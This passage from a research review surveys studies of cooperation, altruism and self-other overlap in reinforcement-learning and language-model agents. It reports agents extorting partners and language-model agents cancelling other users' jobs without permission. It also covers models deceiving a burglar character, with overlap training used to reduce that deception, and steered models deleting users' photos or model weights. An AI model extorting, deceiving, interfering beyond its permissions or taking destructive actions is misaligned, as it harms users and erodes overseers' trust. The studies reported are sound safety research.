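Here a is the agent's action, a′ is the partner's next action, and p(a′) is the probability of a′ averaged over the actions the agent could have taken. The sum runs over the partner's possible actions. Suppose a partner turns left half the time on average, but 90% of the time after seeing the agent move left. With base-2 logarithms, the agent's reward for moving left is 0.53. The reward is zero if the agent's move doesn't change the probabilities of the partner's actions.

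In the basic version, the researchers read these probabilities directly from the partner's network. In a second version, agents earned the reward for messages that changed what others did. In a third, each agent learned a model of the others and used it to estimate its own influence on them. The table gives the total reward for groups of five agents.

| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
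| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than selfish learning, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. These results are also the best from a search over many settings. In Harvest, the researchers excluded runs in which one agent had failed to learn to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor raised the total. The exclusion was fair, and the effect is another reason not to treat a high total as a sign of cooperation.

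The influence reward led to some useful signalling. One agent in Clean Up moved only when going after an apple, so agents that couldn't see the orchard could tell from its movements whether there were apples to eat. The messages also seem to have been useful. The listeners' actions were trained only on apples and fines, so they had no reason to respond to a message unless it helped them, and the agents that others influenced most tended to earn the most reward.

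Without messages, an agent can influence its partner by pointing out an apple or by blocking the partner's way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence could be non-cooperative and that the results may depend on the game.

They also trained agents that valued each other's rewards directly, with a weight of 0.85. These groups earned more than selfish groups in both games, but the rewards were very unequal within each group. In Clean Up, every solution with a total reward above 20 left at least one agent with zero or negative reward.

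### Gifts that improved the agents' aim

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let selfish agents reward each other. These agents could choose whether to give, whereas LASE's gifts follow a formula. Ten agents played Harvest with a gifting beam that split a reward of 1 equally among all agents in range. Under the "zero-sum" rule, the giver lost 1. Under two other rules, the gift came out of a separate budget instead of the giver's reward. One rule set this budget at 40 per episode, and the other added 1 to it for every two apples the agent collected.

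Only zero-sum gifts, which are deducted from the giver's own reward, prevented the collapse. Groups whose gifts took nothing from the giver went through the same slump as groups with no gifts, from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. Performance in the zero-sum groups dipped slightly and reached its best level nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than in the others.

The main reason seems to have been early practice at shooting rather than generosity. Agents often act at random early in training, so they often gave by accident, and under the zero-sum rule they lost a point whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to shoot whoever was in front of them to avoid these losses. They were then already good shots when apples became scarce, and could remove competitors sooner.

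The gifts may have encouraged some restraint as well. The researchers took copies of the agents from different points in training and tested them with both beams switched off. For a while the zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others, but eventually all became greedy. By the end of training, they had also almost stopped giving. The agents all looked alike, so they couldn't direct their gifts to those who gave in return, and a selfish agent did best by accepting gifts and giving none.

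### Learning about a partner that is also learning

An ordinary learner treats its partners as part of the environment. Because the partners are also learning, the learner could instead consider how its behaviour will change theirs. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published an early method for doing this, LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that independent learners kept defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while LOLA agents surprised the researchers by rediscovering tit-for-tat.

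LOLA needs an explicit model of how its opponent learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced this model with a network that takes a long history of play as input, and proposed an explanation of when such agents cooperate (*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, 2024). Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues tested that explanation with a simpler kind of training (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026).

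Their agents played games of 100 rounds. Half of an agent's games were against another learner, and the rest were against simple opponents, chosen at random, that followed fixed rules based only on the previous round. The agent didn't know which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told them who they were playing, or removed the simple opponents, they ended up defecting.

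The reason is extortion. A partner that learns to maximize its own payoff will accept a low one if the alternative is lower. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent could alternate between cooperating and defecting, and threaten to defect forever if its partner ever defected. If the partner kept cooperating, it would average 1.5 per round and the agent would average 4. Permanent defection would bring the partner only 1 per round, so it does best to keep cooperating.

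Weis and colleagues took an agent that had learned to adapt during a game, stopped training it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. The researchers then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate, and both cooperated more over time.

This is an impressive result for a standard learning method, and the researchers hope it will apply to large language models, which also train on varied material and adapt to recent input. But the cooperation depends on each agent's ability to put pressure on the other, and when one agent could no longer learn, the other exploited it.

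Researchers have also trained language models to take account of a partner's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one model learned to steer another. When the researchers changed the first model's payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the pair cooperated in every run. The paper also covers steering that exploits the other player, so the ability to steer helps a partner only if the payoffs favour helping.

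*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with a related method. The model cooperated with copies of itself and with a partner that always cooperated, and it defected against a partner that always defected. Its cooperation with the partner that always cooperated is interesting because a selfish player could have exploited that partner safely, but it might only reflect a habit. Tit-for-tat also cooperates with anyone who cooperates, and a model that had learned something similar would do the same until further training taught it that this partner never retaliates.

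### Evolving the motive itself

Selfish learners also cooperate more when cooperators can find each other. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), researchers commonly find that this cooperation depends mainly on a rule for choosing partners that makes cooperators meet more often or stay together longer. Who meets whom matters in the same way when the agents' motives can evolve.

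Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, gave each agent a policy network, which chose its actions, and a small reward network. The reward network received a running total of every agent's recent rewards and produced an intrinsic reward:

u = vᵀ max(0, Wᵀf + b)

Here f is the list of running totals, and W, b and v are the network's adjustable numbers. The agent learned from its ordinary reward plus u. Depending on W, b and v, other agents' success could raise u, lower it or leave it unchanged.

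The policy network learned by reinforcement from every stretch of play, and the reward network's weights stayed fixed during this learning. The reward networks changed more slowly, as the more successful members of a population of 50 replaced the less successful ones, with small random changes to their reward networks. Success was apples collected minus fines, excluding u, so an agent couldn't get ahead merely by evolving to reward itself.

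The researchers either chose the five players for each game at random or ranked agents by their recent cooperation and grouped similar ones together. They measured cooperation in Clean Up by how much an agent had cleaned, and in Harvest by how far its return fell below the average. In another version, all five players used the same reward network. The researchers still selected policies by individual return, but they selected the shared network by the group's total return.

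| Matching | Reward network | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Similar agents together | None | No better | No better |
| Similar agents together | One per agent | High | High |
| Random | Shared by the group | High | High |

With random matching, an agent whose reward network made it clean the river would feed four others that might do nothing in return. Those others would do better and leave more copies, so individual reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish. Matching similar agents protected the cleaners from this, but agents without a reward network still never learned to clean, because they had no immediate reason to.

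The shared network instead solved the problem by giving all five players the same motive, so no player could do better than the rest by having a more selfish one. These groups did about as well as groups with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

Different motives evolved in the two games. In Clean Up, Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network was more complicated, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because an agent in that game also has to respond when others eat too much.

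Of the systems in these experiments, the Clean Up network comes closest to showing concern for others that nobody specified, because other agents' apples came to count in what each agent pursued. But the researchers did a lot to make this possible. They gave the network the other agents' exact rewards as input, and they judged the shared network by the welfare of the whole group. When agents had individual networks, the researchers judged each agent only by its own return, but also supplied a reliable measure of cooperativeness and used it to choose which agents played together.

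### Robots and Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a formula for when selection favours altruism. Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964, states that a helpful trait spreads if

rb > c

where c is what helping costs the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness plays much the same part here as the other-regarding weight does in a designed agent. If helping costs 1 and brings a relative 4, selection favours it when r is above 0.25.

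Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated versions of Alice, a wheeled robot about four centimetres tall. Eight robots pushed eight food items towards a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the credit, worth c, or share it, in which case it got nothing and the other seven divided b equally. Each robot had a neural network with 33 connections, and one of the network's outputs determined whether the robot shared.

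The researchers evolved populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. They used clones to set the average relatedness within groups at about 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and combined each level with five ratios of cost to benefit. They repeated each of the 25 combinations 20 times.

Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots kept sharing about half the time, as they had at the start. Among unrelated robots, sharing stayed close to zero even when the others gained a hundred times what the sharer gave up. The robots couldn't remember past encounters, so reciprocity doesn't explain why related robots shared.

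*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that robots without memory evolved to help each other often when they were clones. Those paired with unrelated partners actively avoided helping, so they helped less than they would have by accident.

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule need not come from family. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the general form of the rule also covers "greenbeard" effects, in which carriers of a gene recognise and help each other. Wang's matchmaker works in a similar way. Her shared reward network goes further, because everyone in the group has the same network and is effectively a clone for that one trait.

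In biology, helping counts as altruism if it lowers the helper's own reproductive success, and by that standard the related robots were altruists. They show less sign of concern in the sense used here, because a robot could not detect whether the others needed food and never weighed their gains against its own. Its tendency to share evolved over hundreds of generations because the gains to related robots outweighed the sharer's loss.

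### Language-model agents with shared resources

Developers train language models on a great deal of text about sharing and also train them to be helpful, so the models don't start out as blank, selfish learners. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) put five copies of GPT-6-Luna into a game like Clean Up and gave each one a role in its instructions. Some were cooperators, while the others had instructions that included the sentence "What the other agents earn does not matter to you."

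The game was still a social dilemma because an agent that exploited four cooperators earned more than it would have by joining them. But a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than an agent in a group where everyone defected, since its cleaning produced some apples. The experiment used a short passage of text to set how much an agent was supposed to care about the others, without changing the model.

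Real agents usually have instructions to serve somebody. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when several people each send an agent to use the same limited resource. They wrote 77 scenarios. In some, researchers shared a budget for running jobs overnight. In others, programmers competed to merge their code before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, or a group of people placed a joint order or booking. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model in every setting.

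The researchers compared a team of separate agents, which could exchange messages, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives the results for the two Claude models as percentages of the best possible outcome.

| Resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
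| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the joint orders and bookings, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

Much of the evidence suggests that these failures come from poor coordination, even though they look like selfishness. In the job-budget scenarios, most agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the joint orders, the agent that placed the order nearly always received the request but often hadn't read it before ordering. Blocking the checkout until that agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of the failed Sonnet 5 runs, although some of these would have succeeded on a second try anyway. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score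 to 95%, well above the coordinator's.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a failure that involves even less selfishness. Nine agents chose between two services that could together complete eight jobs. Agents with identical information tended to make the same choice, which left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number helped because it led them to choose differently.

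In the job-budget scenarios, some agents did harm each other's interests. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. But runs with interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because some of the cancelled jobs mattered less. Opus 5 left much of the shared budget's value unused, even though it never interfered. As in Harvest, one can't infer an agent's regard for others from the group's score.

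### Partners that can do nothing in return

To tell care from self-interested cooperation, researchers have to remove whatever an agent gains by helping. In these games, that means giving it a partner that can't repay it, punish it or be of any use to it. Few of the studies did this.

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents in Harvest. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did. It harvested its territory sustainably, as an owner would, but the others were still competing with it for apples, so the experiment tested restraint more than helping.

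Jaques and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which one agent was trapped in a box and another could release it or eat apples, which never ran out. The trapped agent could not repay or punish anyone. A selfish agent never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. The apparent rescue served the rescuer's own reward, which jumped when the box opened because an agent that can move is far easier to influence than one that can't. An agent with the same motive might trap another if that had a large enough effect on what the other did next.

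*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* reports no test of this kind, and neither do Wang and colleagues or Paliskara and colleagues. It is a pity that Wang and colleagues don't, because an agent that had evolved to find others' rewards rewarding ought to pass. Paliskara's agents all drew on the same resource, so they always had something to gain or lose from one another. A suitable test would be to give one agent's user everything they had asked for, and check whether the agent then gave its spare budget to another user's agent.

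In the clearest test, reported in their paper's supplement, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms. The first could affect the second only by pressing a button, and the second could do nothing in return. In one game, all the apples began in the first agent's room, and the button sent any uneaten apples to the second agent. In another, the first agent had twice as many apples as the second, and the button created extra apples for the second without any loss to the first.

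Selfish agents never pressed the button, even when giving was free. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in both games, including the one in which they lost every apple they gave. They helped without depending on any return, so they can more plausibly be described as concerned for others than the cooperators in Harvest or the extortionists in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their help came from the guilt term that the designers had written into their reward.

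The researchers also tried envious agents in a third game, where the poorer agent could press a button to destroy the richer one's remaining apples. It pressed the button even though it gained nothing by doing so. Even guilt is a narrow form of concern, because it gives an agent no reason to help a partner that has more apples, however badly that partner needs them.

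## Shared representations of self and other in trained networks

An agent might come to value another's welfare without a designed reward term such as guilt, if what it had learned about its own hunger or pain carried over to another agent's. Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that mammals acquire a basic form of empathy this way, and that AI systems with a similar design might too.

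### From my pain to yours

Millidge's argument has four steps.

1. An agent receives rewards in only a few of the situations it could meet. To plan, it needs a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the reward in situations it has never experienced.
2. The reward model doesn't work directly on sights and sounds. It scores the patterns of activity in the agent's *world model*, which the agent builds up by learning to predict its surroundings.
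3. An efficient world model uses similar patterns for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain". To keep them entirely separate, the agent would have to learn every concept twice, which would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.
4. A reward model that has learned to give one pattern a low score will also give fairly low scores to similar patterns.

The agent therefore scores another's pain as bad, although its reward has only ever depended on its own pain. If it chooses actions by these scores, it has a motive to relieve the other's pain. In Millidge's account, this transfer is an error that arises in the reward model without being programmed, whereas in Empathic DQN it is written in explicitly.

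Millidge distinguishes this from cognitive empathy. He expects any sufficiently good world model to learn to simulate other minds because doing so improves its predictions, but simulating a mind does not give an agent a motive to help. In his example, the theoretical agent AIXI simulates a person's distress perfectly and uses the result to exploit them.

If Millidge is right, empathy should come in degrees and be strongest towards those most like oneself. It might also grow with the size of the model, although a larger model could draw finer distinctions between self and other. Millidge points out that people empathise less with more distantly related species, and that rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. He also cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents, who at first responded to suffering on both sides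 and then suppressed their response to the other group.

These findings fit the argument, but they don't favour it over the usual explanation, that empathy evolved in social animals because it was useful. An artificial agent would be a better test, because it has no ancestors who gained by helping.

### Why the spillover might not last

Steven Byrnes (2024) argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon correct a reward model that predicts a reward for you when someone else receives one. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time, but after one bite the child has a separate opinion of feta. Similarly, watching a friend eat tofu leaves you with no taste in your mouth and just as hungry. If your reward model predicted a reward, it was wrong, and learning reduces the error. This is much the same as the earlier objection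 to generalisation in Q-learning.

An example with invented numbers shows how the spillover and the correction work. A reward model detects the features "pain", "mine" and "someone else's". It predicts the reward by adding the weights of the features present, and after an error it adjusts those weights by equal amounts. The weights start at zero. The agent's own pain brings a reward of −1, and another's pain brings a reward of 0.

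| What the model has learned from | Weight on "pain" | Weight on "mine" | Weight on "someone else's" | Prediction for own pain | Prediction for another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain only | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Own and another's pain | −0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 | −1 | 0 |

At first the agent dislikes another's pain half as much as its own, as Millidge expects. With more experience, this dislike disappears. The "pain" feature is still active in both cases and still has a negative weight, but the model has learned a second weight that cancels it. Byrnes likewise expects the overlap in meaning to last, because the concept of tofu is the same whoever eats it, but not the overlap in motivation. He also thinks evolution may have used the lasting overlap as part of a more specific mechanism for empathy.

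Millidge accepted much of this in the discussion below his essay. He agreed that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect, and noted that people become desensitised to things they see often. He suggested that the brain might detect whether empathy has been triggered by a friend or an enemy, then supply a real reward or penalty to match. Spillover would then be a starting point that evolution, or an engineer, could strengthen. This is plausible, but it is a large concession, because a mechanism that supplies reward when a friend is happy is an other-regarding term that something has to add.

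Spillover could last without such a mechanism if the reward model were never corrected. An engineer might train the reward model on the agent's own experience and freeze it before the agent met anyone else, which would leave the agent in the first row of the table. Or another's welfare might actually predict the agent's own reward, as a parent's welfare predicts a small child's. When a commenter raised the second possibility, Byrnes replied that people drop childhood habits once their circumstances change. He gave the example that he didn't drive as a child, because it was illegal and dangerous, but started without hesitation when he was old enough.

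An experiment could decide between Millidge's argument and Byrnes's. Researchers would reward the holder only for its own energy, let it learn a reward model, and put it behind the mesh with a starving partner that could never do anything for it. They would measure how much of its own reward it gave up to feed the partner, first at the start and again after it had watched the partner eat and starve many times. If Millidge is right, the holder will give up some reward at the start, and more for partners that resemble it. If Byrnes is right, it will have stopped helping by the second measurement. A second group of holders, with entirely separate representations of self and other, would show whether overlap between those representations caused the helping.

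A search found no such experiment. In the closest studies described earlier, selfish agents never opened a trapped agent's box or pressed a button to give others free apples. Both results are consistent with Byrnes's view, but the researchers were not studying shared representations, and any early spillover could have faded before they tested the agents.

The evidence is indirect: some researchers have looked for overlap between representations of self and other in networks after ordinary training, and others have imposed it. Neither kind of result shows by itself that an agent with more overlap treats others better.

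### Overlap that appears during training

Millidge's third step implies that networks trained around other agents should develop units that work like mirror neurons. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Wyrick (2025) looked for such units in small networks that learned to play a game called Frog and Toad.

The two characters travel along a strip of ground 32 spaces wide. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character with none left is stuck until it catches a fly or the other one helps. The strip scrolls only if both keep moving, so a stranded Toad holds Frog up as well. Frog has four possible actions:

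- Hop moves it one space and earns a point.
- Jump can catch a fly, which restores up to 4 units of energy.
- Leap moves it five spaces and costs 1 unit.
- Help costs it 1 unit and gives Toad 2.

Wyrick generated about six million game states by random play and wrote a function that labelled each with roughly the best action for Frog. The networks then learned to reproduce the labels. "Help" was one of the four labels, so they learned to help in the states that Wyrick's function had labelled that way. Their training used no rewards and did not require them to trade off Frog's welfare against Toad's. In this game, rescuing Toad was usually in Frog's interest anyway.

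Wyrick trained networks in 50 configurations, with one to three hidden layers, and saved over 3,500 checkpoints, which are copies of a network at different stages of training. For each neuron, Wyrick compared its average activity when neither character was in distress with its activity when only Frog was, and when only Toad was:

score = min(increase when Frog is in distress, increase when Toad is in distress)

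The Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index is the average score over all the neurons in the network. Each neuron's score is the smaller of its two increases in activity, one for Frog's distress and one for Toad's, so a neuron scores well only if it responds to both. In one network, the activity of neuron 7 rose by 0.052 for Frog and 0.037 for Toad, so it scored 0.037. The activity of neuron 11 rose by 0.066 for Toad but only 0.005 for Frog, so it scored 0.005. Four of the 17 neurons in the first layer responded clearly to both characters.

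This is less surprising than it sounds, because the input used the same symbol for both kinds of distress. A hopping Frog appeared as a 4, a hopping Toad as a 5, and either of them in distress as a 9. A neuron that just added these numbers would get 9 when both were hopping, 13 when only Toad was in distress, 14 when only Frog was, and 18 when both were. All four mirror-like neurons ranked the situations in this order, so they may have been detecting large numbers.

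The index also peaked early, rising sharply as soon as a network became basically competent and then falling steadily while the network kept improving. Wyrick suggests that shared representations are richest when a network most needs to be flexible. A simpler explanation is that the network first learned to detect that an agent was in trouble and then learned to tell which one. The distinction matters because a stranded Frog should jump for flies, while a Frog with a stranded partner should often help. Byrnes's argument would also predict this decline.

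Wyrick also traced the connections from the mirror-like neurons to the network's actions and found that they led mainly to "leap", which carries Frog away from rough ground. Wyrick interprets this to mean that a network that can't distinguish its own distress from another's defaults to protecting itself, which resembles the personal distress of Batson's bystanders. One route to "help" bypassed the mirror-like neurons and relied on neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress.

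A second route to "help" combined the mirror-like neurons with those specific to Toad, and Wyrick regards it as a functional version of affective empathy. Even in this route, the Toad-specific neurons supplied about three quarters of the input, estimated by multiplying each listed connection weight by the neuron's average activity when Toad was in distress. Wyrick inferred all these routes from the connection weights and did not switch off the mirror-like neurons to see whether helping stopped.

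Language models are a harder case because they learn from text in which people describe both their own feelings and other people's. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) examined 25 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They computed a "pain direction" for each model by taking its average internal activity on sentences about pain and subtracting its average on control sentences, such as ones about fear, anger or harmless bodily sensations. They could then measure how far the model's activity pointed along that direction in any conversation. They built directions for fear and negative emotion in a similar way.

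They then ran 420 short conversations through the models. The table gives the average reading just before the model's reply, in standard deviations above or below the mean across all conversations.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User insults, rejects or threatens the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User describes their own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
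| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

The models' activity moved along the fear and negative-emotion directions whether the model or the user was in trouble, but along the pain direction only when the user targeted the model. When the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone, the pain reading was −1.43, the lowest of any category and below the reading for factual questions.

So these models' representations of self and other partly overlap. A reward model attached to the fear direction could spread value from one to the other, while one attached to the pain direction probably wouldn't. This difference is partly due to the method, because subtracting the control sentences removed much of what pain has in common with fear and anger. A pain direction that kept this common part might well have responded more to users' suffering.

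It is also unclear whether "self" here means the model. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke every line, and took the reading just before the user's reply. The pattern barely changed, with readings of +0.46 for harm to the user and −0.52 for the assistant's suffering. The direction may therefore track the pain of whoever speaks next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a commentary on that work, they too found distinct representations for the present speaker and the other speaker.

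### Overlap that researchers impose

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) at the company AE Studio tried to create self-other overlap deliberately. They were inspired by brain studies showing that people who have performed extreme acts of altruism have more overlap between their responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits have less. The researchers reasoned that more overlap might make an AI system less deceptive.

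The researchers tested three language models on a story in which the model plays a character in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds an expensive object and another holds a cheap one, and only the model's character knows which is which. Both characters want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. The researchers counted the answer as deception if the model pointed Bob to the cheap object.

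For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, *you* intend to steal an object and have to recommend a room to *yourself*. In the other, *Bob* intends to steal it and you have to recommend a room to *Bob*. They ran both prompts through the model, recorded the activity A at one of its attention layers, and adjusted the model to reduce

overlap loss = average of (A for self − A for Bob)²

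The training did not specify which room the model should name. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers on stories with new objects and rooms, and scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of general ability.

| Model | Deceptive before | With a request to be honest | After overlap training | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.3 |
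| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.5 |

These effects are large for a method that needs so little compute. Training all three models five times each took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor. The starting rate seems to depend on details of the set-up, since the workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%. Honesty prompts did help some models in a different game. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports that a reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced deception in 8 of 18 models.

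The training carried over well to versions of the story with a different name, goal or wording. Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the models on two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The larger models became almost entirely honest in both, but Mistral still deceived Bob in 99.7% of treasure hunts and 59% of escape rooms.

The link between overlap and honesty is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 percentage points, but the average difference between self and other activity across one main type of layer stayed at 0.527. The researchers then checked the attention layers, where they had made their adjustments, and found that the difference there fell from 11 to 7.67. They compared overlap training only with the original model and the honesty prompt, so they did not test whether the prompts had to involve the self. Training the models to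 respond more similarly to some other pair of prompts might also have disrupted their deception.

#### Overlap in a reinforcement learner

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a blue agent that knew which of two landmarks was the goal. A red agent couldn't tell the landmarks apart, so it followed the blue agent and was trapped if it reached the wrong landmark. The researchers rewarded one version of the blue agent when red was near the wrong landmark, and it learned to lead red there before going to the goal. An honest version, without this reward, went straight to the goal.

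The researchers then gave the deceptive agent 10,000 episodes of overlap training while still rewarding deception, and it came to behave much like the honest agent. Average overlap also distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones every time, given at least 500 episodes for each agent.

In this experiment, the "self" activity was the blue agent's activity when red was out of view, and the "other" activity was its activity when the researchers edited the same observation to put red in view. Training the two to match teaches the blue agent to respond as if red weren't there, and an agent that ignores its follower can't lure it into a trap. This would also explain why the lie detector works, because an honest agent has little reason to react to red. A food holder trained this way would act the same whether or not a starving partner was behind the mesh, so it would presumably eat the food.

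### Does less deception mean more concern?

In the burglary story, an honest answer has a simpler explanation than generosity, even though it helps Bob and means the model loses the object it wants. If the model had to recommend a room to itself, it would choose the one containing the expensive object it wants to steal. Making it process Bob's case in the same way leads it to recommend the same room, whether or not it gives any weight to Bob's welfare.

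To separate these explanations, researchers could use a story in which Bob is looking for his cheap reading glasses while the model's goal is to get a diamond. A model that cared about Bob would direct him to the glasses, but one that had merged his goals with its own might send him to the diamond. This is the same problem as with the bitter fruit.

Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models could still tell themselves from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the trained models reported Bob's belief about its location correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. That is reassuring about beliefs, but the test didn't cover wants. The researchers propose increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and of the user's, which they warn will need careful balancing.

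Concern and honesty can also conflict. If Bob asks where the frightened owner of the house is hiding, the caring answer is a lie or a refusal. In such a case, fewer lies would be a bad sign, but the published tests don't include one.

Ordinary training can also reduce deception. *Deception in Dialogue* describes a reinforcement-learning method that cut deceptive behaviour in conversations by 77.6%. Evidently, a model can become more honest because its training rewards honesty, much as a trader may deal fairly to keep customers.

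There is some evidence that deception and antisocial traits go together in language models. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models towards narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The models' average score for deceptive lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44. Their score for prosocial honesty fell only from 2.41 to 2.31, a small change compared with the variation between models. Even a strong link would not show that making a model lie less makes it care more.

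A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of overlap training. Kuhn and colleagues criticise the method for relying mainly on intuition and note that it depends on correctly identifying where a network represents self and other. Results from Tagliabue and colleagues suggest this is difficult. If a model's "self" is sometimes just the next speaker, prompts about "you" and "Bob" may not reach whatever guides its behaviour in other settings.

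Measuring a model's concern for others requires choices in which it must give something up, because other measures can overstate that concern. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 24 models strongly associated altruism with good things and rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average, but made the altruistic choice only 65.6% of the time. A model could likewise have heavily overlapping representations of itself and others and still keep the food instead of sharing it.

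Sharing more pain might even make a model more dangerous. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop replying that an AI feels no pain, then increased activity along the pain direction. They offered the models buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. The models pressed these buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without the increase, even when pressing gained them nothing. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions was unchanged, so it wasn't simply confused.

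The researchers think the added pain disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm more than it drove them to seek relief. Nobody has yet trained a model so that a user's suffering activates this direction. Such a model would share the user's pain in a fairly literal sense, and this evidence suggests it might be more likely to delete the user's photos.
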